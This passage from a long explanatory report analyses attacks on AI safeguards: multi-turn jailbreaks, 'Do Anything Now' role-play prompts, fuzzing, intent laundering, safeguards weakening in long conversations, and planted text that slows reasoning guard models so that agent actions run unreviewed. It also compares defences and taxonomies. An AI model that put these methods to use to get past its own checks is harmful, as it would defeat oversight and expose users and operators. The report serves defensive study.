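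Rahman and colleagues report that the training preserved the models' general abilities, and most of their scores support this. But Qwen's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 70% with general data alone to 63% with XGuard-Train, and to 33% with SafeMTData. The safety side effects they discuss were found in single-message tests, which can't show whether a trained model becomes too suspicious in conversation. A shop would also need to know how often its assistant now refuses an honest customer who asks several questions about labels.

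Training on conversations addresses the effect of earlier turns most directly, since the examples include harmless beginnings that lead to harmful requests. It can help against split requests only if the model learns to consider its answers in combination. Someone who asks for each part in a separate chat would still get past this defense, because no single conversation contains all the parts.

### Long conversations without an attacker

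Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to break them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which discusses people in severe distress, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, a user who mentions suicidal thoughts at first gets a helpline number, but after many messages over a long period gets an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI did not publish failure rates or say how long a conversation had to be before the problem appeared.

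OpenAI describes the model itself as becoming less reliable in long conversations, which fits the explanation that earlier turns change how it processes later ones. Some failures would occur even if the safeguards never weakened, because a longer conversation has more messages to get wrong. A user in distress isn't rewording a refused request or hiding its purpose, so neither repeated attempts in the usual sense nor deliberate splitting of a request across turns explains these failures.

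These conversations are also longer than the attacks. X-Teaming's successful attacks took about four turns on average and used between roughly 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, a small part of what most of the models could read at once, so the models had probably not lost track of anything. Guardrails may fail for other reasons in a conversation that lasts for weeks, so fixing one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

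A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. This plan fits Cisco's later result for Grok, although Cisco tested deliberate attacks. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which were based on real cases and chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI wrote the test and graded its own models, and it warns that such results don't represent ordinary traffic. Clinicians who reviewed replies to sensitive messages agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that a reliable answer is hard to define.

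According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), the company trained ChatGPT to be more careful by looking for signs of risk that build up over a conversation and interpreting later requests in light of them. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only in serious cases. With something similar, the shop's assistant could connect a question about label colours on Monday with one about discounts on Tuesday, even if the customer had opened a new chat.

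OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It doesn't give the rates before or after, or say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. A 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. For risks that emerge across several conversations, the reported gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

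The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contained errors. An inaccurate summary could make the assistant suspicious of someone who has done nothing wrong. In OpenAI's internal tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. For now, the system covers only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cyber security, where a user is more likely to be splitting up a request on purpose.

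## Reasoning-cost denial of service: making the safety check too slow to use

Reasoning seems to help a model resist multi-turn attacks, as Cisco found with Grok 4.1 Fast. But it takes time, and anyone who writes part of what a model reads can influence how much. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this in reasoning guards, the models that write out an analysis before an agent may act. Text planted where an agent would read it made eight guard models write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. In the worst case, a check took 148 times as long.

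A slow check delays the agent but doesn't by itself let anything harmful through. If the check doesn't finish in time, the system can either let the action through (failing open) or block it (failing closed), and whoever runs the agent has to decide which.

### How someone else's text runs up the bill

A language model reads the whole input in one pass, then writes its output one token at a time. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that each new token takes another full pass through the model, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the output. The server also keeps a working record of the text so far, so a long answer takes up memory as well as time.

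Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the cost of one token. The sender controls the number of input tokens, but the number of reasoning tokens depends on how the model interprets the task. On a hard problem, the reasoning can be far longer than the answer. A few lines of text that make a task look harder can therefore cost much more to process than to send.

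Suppose the shop puts a reasoning guard in front of its assistant. The assistant reads a supplier's web page about the blue kettle and proposes an edit to the shop's kettle page. The guard reads the supplier's page and the proposed edit, then checks whether the edit would reveal next week's sale price. Its reasoning normally takes a few sentences. If the supplier's page contains text that prolongs this reasoning, the guard may write thousands of words before it reaches the same verdict.

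Amplification is how many times more tokens or time a request takes under attack than normally. The price rises with the number of tokens, and providers charge for hidden reasoning at the same rate as for the answer (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, *OVERTHINK*). Customers who pay a flat fee or nothing don't notice the extra cost, which falls on the company running the assistant. That company pays even if the reasoning uses up the whole token allowance and the reply is empty.

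OpenAI has said that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some launches. At 16%, making every check use ten times as much computing would raise the total to about 2.4 times its normal level, although an attacker could rarely reach every check.

The delay also grows with the number of tokens, and it spreads to other users when they share a server. If a fraction *f* of requests each takes *A* times as long as normal, those requests use this share of the server's time:

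*fA* / (1 − *f* + *fA*)

If 10% of requests take 6.5 times as long as the others, they take up 42% of the total processing time. Liu and colleagues simulated a server with 10% malicious traffic and found a share of 64.3%, which corresponds to malicious requests taking about 16 times as long as normal ones (*A* ≈ 16).

An amplification figure also depends heavily on how much the model normally writes. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens on easy questions about a short passage and 7,440 under attack, or 46 times as many. On questions that came with long web pages, it went from 570 to 7,150, or 13 times as many. The attack added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the first ratio is larger mainly because those questions were easier.

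### Attacks on reasoning models in general

Kumar and colleagues' attack, OverThink, plants a harmless but laborious puzzle in a page or document that a model will read while answering a user's question. They tested nine reasoning models from six developers. Depending on the model and the questions, reasoning tokens rose by between 1 and 46 times, while accuracy usually stayed within about ten percentage points of normal. In a single demonstration on ChatGPT, a question about a document took 11 seconds with the original copy and 93 seconds with a copy containing the puzzle. The user still got the right answer, and nothing in it suggested that the model had spent most of its time on something else.

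The puzzle can also have little effect. *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested OverThink on programming problems and found that OpenAI's o3 wrote 951 tokens instead of 769, and finished slightly sooner. The smaller o3-mini went from 839 tokens to 9,200. Zhu and colleagues had a reason to show OverThink failing, because they were promoting a rival attack, which makes the request itself tedious to read and raised o3's output 2.8 times. A puzzle also looks more out of place beside a programming problem than in a page the model has to consult. With OverThink, GPT-5, which is newer than o3, still used 5 to 20 times as many reasoning tokens in Kumar and colleagues' own tests.

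OverThink reaches the model through somebody else's request. In the other general attacks, the attacker sends the request himself, so he needs an account, and the provider can limit how often he uses it. One of these, ThinkTrap, automatically searches for short prompts that keep a model writing. Li and colleagues tested eight models, stopping each answer at 4,096 tokens, and found prompts that reached the limit on all of them. The prompts were 20 tokens long, so each input token produced about 200 output tokens. This ratio compares the output with the prompt, whereas amplification, as used here, compares it with a normal answer. Finding a prompt cost less than 50 cents in the examples they priced. However, prompts found for one model mostly failed on unrelated models, so an attacker would have to repeat the search for each target.

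ReasoningBomb trains one language model to write short, natural-looking questions that make other models reason at length. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including versions of Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The models produced 6 to 7 times as many tokens for these questions as for ordinary ones. The paper's much larger figure of 286.7 is a ratio of output to input, like ThinkTrap's 200.

The fourth attack uses a genetic algorithm that, unlike Unit 42's program, selects the best candidates and builds on them. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, takes apart school and competition mathematics problems, recombines the pieces into problems that no longer make sense, and keeps those that produce the longest reasoning. In tests on four models, answers were on average between 1.3 and 25 times as long as answers to the original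 problems.

The abstract of *Inducing Overthink* reports a 26.1-fold increase in length, which compares DeepSeek-R1's longest answer to the altered competition problems (12,206 tokens) with its longest answer to the originals (467). The 1.3 figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple word problems. Much of DeepSeek-R1's increase didn't require the genetic algorithm's search. Leaving a necessary fact out of the competition problems raised its average answer length from 355 tokens to 4,323, and the algorithm roughly doubled that to 8,817.

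None of these attacks has brought down a commercial service in a published test. Li and colleagues report slowdowns of up to 100 times and throughput as low as 1% of normal, but they measured these on privately hosted servers and sent only a few ordinary queries to commercial ones. One of the test servers ran a small model on four old consumer graphics cards. The researchers sent it ten prompts a minute, and each took about four minutes to process, so about 40 were soon running at once. After 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and requests began to fail. Li and colleagues say in their conference slides that an attacker who forces a model to keep generating occupies a slot on the server. A large provider has far more slots, so filling them would take far more than ten prompts a minute.

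### Slowing down the guard

An agent's guard is easier to overload than a chat service's, because it runs before every action and the agent has to wait for it. It may also read whatever the agent has read. An attacker who can put text on a web page, in a shared file or in a message can therefore reach the guard without an account or any contact with the company running it, though he has to wait for an agent to read the text.

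Attacks designed for chat models do very little to guards. Zhou and colleagues tried six earlier methods, including OverThink, ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb, on a guard built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best of them made it write 1.2 times as much as usual. They attribute this to the guard's narrow job, which leads it to inspect a puzzle on a web page rather than try to solve it. Their own text, developed specifically for guards, made the same model write 27.7 times as much as usual. The comparison covers one model, and they could only partly reproduce two of the six methods, including ThinkTrap.

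The 13- to 63-fold increase comes from tests on eight models with three sets of agent tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared each attack with harmless text of the same length, so the increase isn't simply due to longer input. They describe the result in tokens but counted characters of analysis, which should make little difference to the ratios. They also say the attack transferred to eight further models, but their table lists eight in total, including the small open model on which they developed it. It therefore transferred to seven, which is still strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need access to the target guard.

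They then tried versions of the attack on four kinds of agent. The table gives the results for the most affected route in each case.

| Agent | Where the text was | Measure | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | A project's introductory file | Tokens | 25.9× | 36.3× |
| Several agents working together | A message between agents | Time | 8.0× | 148.2× |
| Web agent | A shop's web page | Time | 27.6× | 131× |
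| Desktop agent | Text on the computer | Time | 14.4× | Not given |

The 148-fold figure comes from a single check that took over 12 minutes, and it is nearly 20 times the average for the same route, which was 8-fold. Results also varied a great deal by subject. Across all routes, token use rose 12.3 times on average for healthcare tasks but only 1.3 times for legal ones. The 25 tasks covered five subjects.

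The coding result is less certain than it looks. Zhou and colleagues describe 20 tasks, but the table of averages counts successes out of three. They also warn that checks for one coding task could grow from 138 seconds to 59 minutes. The 59-minute figure appears to come from multiplying 138 seconds by 25.9, which assumes that every check slows down equally.

In the test with several agents, a single guard checked the work of four workers in turn. One worker read the planted text and held up the guard for over 12 minutes. The other workers had read nothing unusual, but they shared the same queue and waited between 113 and 146 seconds. The whole system completed 23.3% less work.

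### The web-agent test

For the web agent, Zhou and colleagues built a test shop with ten pages and gave the agent ten tasks, such as searching for a product or checking out. A guard reviewed every click. The attack increased the time per check from 1.28 seconds to 35.28 seconds, so a single guard running continuously could complete fewer than two checks a minute, down from about 47.

A busy company would notice the slowdown even if only a few pages were poisoned. Suppose the agents at the kettle shop send ten actions a minute to a single checker with these speeds. If none of the actions involves the poisoned page, the checker is busy about a fifth of the time. If 10% do, it is busy 78% of the time. At about 14% it can no longer keep up, and at 20% the backlog grows by about 150 actions an hour. Several checkers in parallel would raise the 14% limit, but the shop would have to pay for them.

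The checkout task took 168,045 tokens, more than half of the total for all ten tasks, and its safety checks lasted nearly 22 minutes. Without that task, the average increase in tokens would be about 20-fold instead of 39-fold.

Zhou and colleagues then limited each check to 30 seconds. One version of the system allowed any action whose check timed out, and the other blocked it.

| Condition | Tasks completed (of 10) | Seconds per check | Tokens per task | Checks that timed out |
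|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 1.28 | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 | 35.28 | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, allow on timeout | 6 | 22.30 | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, block on timeout | 3 | 57.51 | 5,644 | 34 |

The agent completed six of ten tasks when the guard failed open and three when it failed closed, but with so few tasks this difference could easily be chance. The 95% intervals are about 26% to 88% for failing open and 7% to 65% for failing closed. The agent also completed six tasks under attack instead of five without it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the confused guard had been blocking legitimate actions and that timeouts let the agent get past it, but one extra task is too little to confirm this or to show that the attack improved the agent.

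The number of timeouts is better evidence. The system blocked 34 of 55 actions when it failed closed. When it failed open, 17 checks timed out and those actions went ahead unreviewed. It is hard to explain, though, why checks averaged 57.51 seconds under a 30-second limit, or why five timed out when there was supposedly no limit. Zhou and colleagues don't account for either, so the exact times in the last two rows of the table deserve some caution.

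### When a slow check becomes a bypass

In the version that failed open, the agent completed a purchase in 11 steps, ten of which timed out. It filled in the payment details and placed the order without a completed review. This is alarming in a system that relies on the guard, but the user had asked for the purchase. The test therefore shows that unreviewed actions go ahead when a system fails open, but it doesn't show a harmful action getting through.

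For a harmful action to get through, the agent also has to propose it. Suppose an outsider wants Monday's kettle price. He can plant text that slows the shop's guard, but the delay won't make the assistant publish the price. He also needs an attack that gets the assistant to try, and a system that fails open. If the system fails closed, he can stop the assistant from working but still doesn't learn the price.

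Zhou and colleagues give some evidence of the full sequence. They report that in their test with several agents, the guard used up its token budget and then passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. They don't say how often this happened. Elsewhere, they describe such a bypass as a plausible consequence of failing open and say their claim about slowing the guard doesn't depend on it.

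They say the attacker wins whether the system fails open or fails closed. This is true only if he would be equally happy with either result. A competitor who wants to disrupt the shop benefits when the assistant stops. Someone who wants the price gets nothing from a system that fails closed, and the blocked actions may alert the shop to the planted text.

Commercial coding agents may be less exposed than the open-source one Zhou and colleagues tested. They chose it because they couldn't see the guards' output in commercial products, and said that Claude Code's automatic mode has the same design, in which one model both does the work and judges the risk. But Anthropic describes a separate classifier that doesn't receive web pages or file contents. Text on a page can't directly prolong a check that doesn't receive it, although the agent could still copy some of it into a proposed action. OpenAI's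 reviewer does receive what the agent's tools return, so in principle it is more vulnerable to this kind of attack, but Zhou and colleagues tested neither product.

### Do stronger guards fare worse?

Zhou and colleagues argue that switching to a more capable guard makes the problem worse, because models with stronger reasoning write more, but their own results are mixed. The table shows one set of tasks and one version of the attack. The normal lengths are calculated from the other two columns.

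| Guard model | Normal analysis (characters) | Under attack (characters) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1,400 | 80,803 | 59.2× |
| TS-Guard-8B | about 950 | 42,959 | 45.2× |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 2,200 | 61,981 | 27.7× |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 1,400 | 36,066 | 25.2× |
| GLM-4.7 | about 1,600 | 38,644 | 24.0× |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 20,900 | 482,344 | 23.1× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 1,300 | 28,872 | 22.1× |
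| GPT-4o-mini | about 700 | 14,103 | 20.6× |

The large model DeepSeek-V3.2 had the biggest increase, which fits the claim, but the second biggest was in a small model, TS-Guard-8B. The researchers had developed the attack on TS-Guard-8B, so it was bound to do badly. Gemini 3 Flash is far newer than GPT-4o-mini but had almost the same increase. Qwen3.5-9B, also small, wrote by far the most in total, mainly because it writes a lot even without the attack. A company that pays for tokens would care more about Qwen's 482,344 characters than about DeepSeek's higher ratio.

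In the web-agent test, by contrast, the same planted text multiplied token use by 39.3 for GPT-4o-mini, which does no separate reasoning, but by only 4.5 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 2.7 for Qwen3.5-9B. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the weakness depends on how readily a model follows instructions, not on how deeply it reasons, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about stronger reasoning. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning protects a model, because a model that normally reasons at length starts from a higher token count and so tends to have a lower ratio.

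A fair test would use several sizes of the same model, with the same instructions and an attack developed on a different model. The current evidence gives companies no good reason to choose a weaker guard in the hope of avoiding the attack, especially since a weaker guard might miss dangerous actions more often.

### Limiting the cost of a check

Filters that look for malicious instructions don't help much, because the planted text contains no harmful request. One widely used detector gave Zhou and colleagues' text less than a 0.1% probability of being an attack. Kumar and colleagues got OverThink past three other guardrail products.

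Cleaning up the text before the model reads it can make the model less accurate. In a small test, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o remove everything irrelevant to the user's question. When the puzzle was written to fit the page's subject, this removed the extra reasoning but halved the model's accuracy, from 60% to 30%. With a generic puzzle, the model still used six times the normal number of tokens and got no answers right. Rewording the page worked better. The model then did 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal amount of reasoning, and its accuracy was 40% to 50%. A guard that lost a similar amount of accuracy would allow more dangerous actions or block more harmless ones.

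The most direct remedy is a token budget, which cuts off the analysis at a fixed length. If a check normally takes *b* tokens and the limit is *M*, amplification can't exceed *M*/*b*. The desktop agent's guard ran three checks per action and normally used 504 tokens in total. Under attack it used 9,284, and two of the checks stopped only when they reached their limit of 4,096. A limit of 500 tokens per check would have kept the total to about three times normal, while still allowing each check to run to about three times its usual length.

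Li and colleagues found that limiting answers to 1,024 tokens hardly helped their small server and that only a limit of 128 kept it stable, which they considered too short for users. A guard can work with a much tighter limit than a chat service because nobody is waiting to read its analysis, though difficult cases may still need more tokens. Lowering the model's reasoning-effort setting is no substitute for a limit, since o1 on its low setting still went from 345 reasoning tokens to 4,940 under OverThink.

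The 30-second limit in the web-agent test cut tokens per task from 31,203 to 2,409 when the system failed open and 5,644 when it failed closed, compared with 793 normally. But the limit couldn't supply a verdict, which is the main weakness of any budget and the reason Zhou and colleagues regard budgets as moving the problem elsewhere.

Detecting repetition might stop some runaway checks earlier. In 20 of the 48 results in Zhou and colleagues' main table, the guard fell into a loop, repeating itself more than ten times, but the results without loops still included increases of up to about 44 times. When Li and colleagues used a repetition detector against ThinkTrap, the server still collapsed after a few dozen prompts, because the answers rambled without repeating the same words.

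A classifier that returns only a score or a short verdict avoids most of the problem, since it has no long analysis to prolong. The desktop agent's guard is similar, because its developers trained it to write a brief analysis and stop. Planted text alone didn't overcome that training, so to get the 14-fold delay, Zhou and colleagues also forced the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped. They describe an attacker who can't change how the guard runs, so this result seems to require more access than that attacker has. It is better read as evidence that short-output guards resist the attack. However, a classifier that doesn't reason may handle unusual cases less well.

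A system that combines a quick filter with a reasoning step, as Anthropic's two-step action check does, could keep the filter's verdict and block the action if the reasoning step ran out of time. According to Anthropic's figures, the filter alone blocks many more harmless actions than the two steps together, but it also misses fewer dangerous ones. An attacker who disabled the reasoning step would therefore make the system more annoying to use but no easier to get past. However, those figures come from ordinary traffic, and planted text might cause the filter to flag far more actions.

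If each agent had a separate queue and its own share of the guard's time, an agent that read the planted text would delay only itself. Li and colleagues tested a related method on a larger server, giving each request 1,024 tokens before sending it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against a single attacker, though legitimate long requests took longer. They warn that the service would still become congested if many attackers sent requests together. A poisoned page that many agents visit would have much the same effect, without any attackers sending requests.

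The last option is to ask a person when a check doesn't finish. In the web-agent test, that could have meant 34 interruptions over ten shopping tasks, and users of Claude Code already approve nearly every request they get. Someone who has just approved 30 delayed clicks is unlikely to examine the next one carefully. Asking a person is more realistic for the few actions that are hard to undo. The shop could let its assistant keep reading supplier pages when a check times out, refuse edits to product pages until a check succeeds, and ask an employee only before sending anything to customers.

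## Whether each method is a new kind of attack

Zhou and colleagues describe slowing down reasoning guards as a new class of vulnerability. Golchin and Wetter call intent laundering a novel jailbreaking method, and Unit 42 argues that its fuzzing differs from earlier jailbreaks because attackers can automate it at volume. Cisco says only that its 2026 figures confirm, on a larger scale, what smaller studies of long conversations had found.

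All four methods build on ideas that were public by 2024. Intent laundering, fuzzing and multi-turn attacks are new versions of known ways to get disallowed output. The attack on reasoning guards has a better claim to be new, because it targets the safety check itself and needs a different kind of text to work. But attacks that aim to use up a system's computing resources are much older than language models.

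### What each method exploits

Intent laundering exploits what a request appears to be about, fuzzing its exact wording, and a multi-turn attack the earlier turns of the conversation. The attack on reasoning guards exploits the computation that a long analysis requires, so it can work even if the guard classifies the request correctly.

These methods can overlap. Some of the single prompts in Cisco's study were soft paraphrases, which succeeded 29% of the time, and its most successful strategy for conversations was role-play, which is similar to fictional framing. The customer could launder her question, generate a hundred variants of the laundered version, and open a conversation with the one that worked best.

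In intent laundering, fuzzing and multi-turn attacks, the attacker is the user, who sends messages and reads the answers. In a reasoning-cost denial-of-service attack on a guard, the attacker only plants text where an agent may read it, and can at most see that the agent has slowed down or failed to act.

He also gains something different, because this method produces a delay, while the others produce an answer, such as a set of instructions or a price. The delay also harms honest users whose agents stall. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful even if the guard blocks the action, as long as it wastes enough computing first. A company that tested its guard only by ASR would miss the problem, because a guard that always reached the right verdict would have an ASR of zero even if the shop's assistant were too slow to use.

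### Earlier versions of the four methods

Asking for forbidden information inside a fiction was already a familiar trick before intent laundering. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were sharing "Do Anything Now" prompts, which asked the model to play a character without rules. In 2023, people were asking for forbidden information in the form of bedtime stories. Intent laundering is subtler because it doesn't tell the model to ignore its rules, and it removes the signs that a rule applies.

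The retry loop also had a close predecessor in PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in October 2023. In PAIR, one language model attacks another, reads its reply and rewrites the request. Golchin and Wetter's contribution is to apply rewording systematically to the standard test sets and show how much refusal rates depend on the way those sets present a request. This finding about measurement would matter even if the attack were entirely familiar.

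Rewording a message to get past a filter is older than chatbots. The research that Golchin and Wetter cite on carefully designed attacks includes a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, who used spam filtering as their test case. A spammer who avoids the words a filter has learned to associate with spam has much the same problem as the customer who avoids "secret" and "leak".

Two well-known automated methods appeared in 2023. GPTFuzzer started with jailbreaks written by people, altered them automatically, and kept the successful ones to alter again. AutoDAN used a genetic algorithm to produce readable jailbreaks, scoring each candidate by how likely the model was to begin a compliant answer to it. Unit 42's 2026 method is simpler in one respect, because its published procedure doesn't select candidates by their results, as both earlier methods did.

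Unit 42's claim about scale is true compared with a single handwritten jailbreak, but GPTFuzzer had already automated the process with only black-box access. Unit 42 adds evidence that an attacker may sometimes succeed with crude edits and without an existing jailbreak.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published Crescendo, the gradual escalation attack, in April 2024. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits Crescendo with introducing this kind of adaptive multi-turn attack. Cisco's 2026 study uses Crescendo by name as one of its five strategies, so it tests a known type of attack on newer models. Its main contribution is to compare the results for single messages and conversations.

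The attack on reasoning guards has several precedents. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that text planted in a web page could give a model a time-consuming task to do before it answered the user. In 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao hid a short string in innocent users' requests, which made a safeguard classify the requests as unsafe and block them.

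By the end of 2024, researchers had published attacks that prolong a model's computation, arrive through planted text, or use a safeguard to deny service. By March 2026, there was enough related work for an overview, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), which tries to map what it calls an emerging area. Zhou and colleagues themselves cite several earlier denial-of-service attacks, including some that make an agent call one tool after another.

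The 2024 attack makes the safeguard give a wrong verdict, while Zhou and colleagues' attack delays the verdict. In a system that fails closed, the customer can't tell the difference, because the assistant refuses a harmless request either way. Zhou and colleagues say that the weakness has no equivalent in earlier safety systems. That is fair as a description of how the attack works, but attackers could already use safeguards to deny service before guards began to reason.

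The most original part of Zhou and colleagues' attack seems to be how it keeps the guard busy. Earlier attacks gave a model an unrelated problem, which guards mostly ignored. Zhou and colleagues' text resembles the analysis a guard is already supposed to write, so the guard can follow it without abandoning its task. When the attack worked, the model was about half as uncertain about each next token as usual. They interpret this as a sign that the model was mechanically filling in a form. Before optimisation, their text left the analysis at roughly its normal length, so the effect depends on more than extra text to read.

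The recent studies appeared in almost the reverse order of these precursors. Cisco's first comparison of conversations came out in 2025, followed by intent laundering in February 2026, Unit 42's fuzzing in March and the attack on guards in June. Their precursors date from 2024 for conversations, 2022 for fictional framing, 2023 for automated jailbreaks and 2021 for sponge examples. The order depends on what counts as a precursor, since rewording would come first if spam filters were included. Either way, the dates of the recent studies don't show attackers moving from one invention to the next.

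### Where the taxonomies put them

Security organisations publish taxonomies so that defenders use the same names for the same attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their taxonomy came out in March 2025, before any of the four headline studies, so it offers a rough test of novelty. The case for calling a method a new kind of attack is stronger if it doesn't fit any of the existing categories.

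Intent laundering, fuzzing and multi-turn attacks don't need a new category. When the aim is to get harmful content, all three fall under what Vassilev and colleagues call misuse, and the attacker only needs to be able to send queries. These categories are broad enough that almost any jailbreak could fit them, but the taxonomy also lists the specific techniques: synonym swapping, role-play, random search, attacks in which one model writes the prompts and another judges the answers, and Crescendo.

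Intent laundering doesn't clearly belong to any one technique. Vassilev and colleagues divide manual jailbreaks into two groups, using terms that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt introduced in 2023. With competing objectives, the attacker creates a conflict between the model's instruction-following and its safety training. With mismatched generalization, the attacker writes something the model can interpret but its safety training didn't cover.

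Synonym swapping is a case of mismatched generalization, and role-play is a case of competing objectives. An invented setting could be either, because it may draw the model into telling a story or may look unlike the requests the model learned to refuse. Golchin and Wetter's experiment doesn't show which of these happens.

The attack on reasoning guards fits the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues as an attack on availability, which means users' timely access to a system. It works through indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions or other text in material that a model will read. The taxonomy lists time-consuming background tasks as one technique for such attacks. But in its examples of planted text that disrupts a service, the text affects the assistant itself, not a separate model that checks the assistant's actions.

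Categories based on the attacker's goal can separate attacks that use the same technique. If someone uses a laundered request to get instructions for a weapon, the attack counts as misuse. If the customer uses one to get Monday's kettle price, it is closer to a privacy compromise, because the price is restricted information that the assistant can see. The attack on a guard can also fall into two categories at once. If the system fails open when the guard runs out of time, and the agent then carries out an attacker's instruction, the result is both a loss of availability and what NIST's taxonomy calls an integrity violation.

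The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models, and released the current edition on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, prompt injection is first, disclosure of sensitive information second and unbounded consumption sixth. The 2025 edition treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which would cover laundering, fuzzing and multi-turn attacks. The kettle price would also come under disclosure of sensitive information.

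The attack on guards belongs under prompt injection because its text arrives through planted material, and under unbounded consumption because it increases costs. According to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the 2025 edition created the unbounded consumption category by expanding an earlier entry on denial of service to include attacks that increase a company's computing bill.

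*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti, reports that the entry rose from tenth place to sixth and now focuses on how cheaply an attacker can impose costs, including by making reasoning models work longer. The higher rank suggests growing concern, but it doesn't measure how often any particular attack succeeds.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the non-profit MITRE, has entries for jailbreaks, prompt injection, denial of service and "cost harvesting", which means making the victim pay for wasted computing. All four methods therefore fit under existing entries in ATLAS too.

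Cisco criticizes ATLAS for describing what attackers can do without defining how to measure a system's vulnerability. Cisco is promoting its own framework, but the criticism is valid, because two jailbreaks can share an ATLAS entry even if one works once in a hundred attempts and the other nearly every time.

### Why the headline rates can't be ranked

The studies measured different things, so comparing their largest figures doesn't show that the filter in Unit 42's test, which passed nearly everything, was the weakest guardrail, or that intent laundering is a stronger attack than a conversation.

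| | Intent laundering | Fuzzing | Multi-turn attacks (Cisco, 2026) | Slowing down guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer attacked** | Refusal | Refusal in three models, a content filter in a fourth | Refusal | Reasoning guard |
| **What the figure counts** | Distinct requests that got a harmful answer | Variants of four questions | Attacks, often several per conversation | How many times longer the guard's analysis became |
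| **Who or what judged success** | GPT-5.1, for harm and practicality | Unit 42, by looking for ingredients, or the filter's own label | Labels already in Cisco's data | No judge, only a measure of length |
| **Tries** | One rewrite, then up to three to five in all | 100 variants per question, each counted separately | Several turns, exact number not reported | Text developed in advance on another guard |
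| **Models** | Ten, the oldest from July 2024 | Four, from 2024 and 2025 | 15 closed models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash |
| **Other layers present** | No | No, each model tested alone | No system prompt or added filter | Not in the main test, but agents were present in later ones |

The unit alone can change the result. Suppose four testers examine the shop's assistant on the same day. The first sends one laundered question about each of 100 products and gets 20 prices, an ASR of 20%. The second sends 100 machine-made variants of the kettle question and gets the price five times, an ASR of 5%. The third holds one conversation about each product and gets 60 prices, an ASR of 60%. The fourth makes the shop's guard take 30 times as long as usual, which isn't a success rate.

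All four results could be accurate. The 5% can't be compared with the 20%, because one measures how often a variant works on a single product and the other measures how many products are vulnerable to a single question. The tester with the lowest rate still got the kettle price, which may be all he wanted. The extra messages may account for much of the 60%.

The judges differ just as much. Golchin and Wetter required practical detail, but Unit 42 didn't. Cisco's 2026 report reuses success labels from an earlier stage of its research without rechecking them. It also doesn't state how many labels came from people and how many from software, or how often reviewers agreed. Cisco warns readers not to treat its figures as absolute rates of harm.

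Vassilev and colleagues say that results in this field are routinely incomparable because researchers use different assumptions and methods. Shared lists of requests help only partly. The taxonomy includes AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT among its benchmarks, and Golchin and Wetter used all three. But another team could use the same requests with ten times as many tries and a more lenient judge, and report a much higher success rate for a weaker attack.

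A fair comparison of laundering, fuzzing and multi-turn attacks would use the same requests, models, filters and judge, and allow each attacker the same number of messages. It would also report how many distinct requests succeeded, so that 100 variants of one question didn't count as 100 separate goals. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues applied similar controls to five multi-turn attacks in *MT-JailBench*, the attacks' ranking changed substantially, even though they were far more alike than the methods compared here.

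Even with identical models and tasks, the attack on guards would need different measures than that comparison uses, such as how many tasks the agent finished on time and how many actions went ahead without a completed check. A 30-fold delay may do no harm if the check normally takes a tenth of a second and the agent works overnight, while a threefold delay could make a live chat unusable.

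## What layered defences achieve and what they cost

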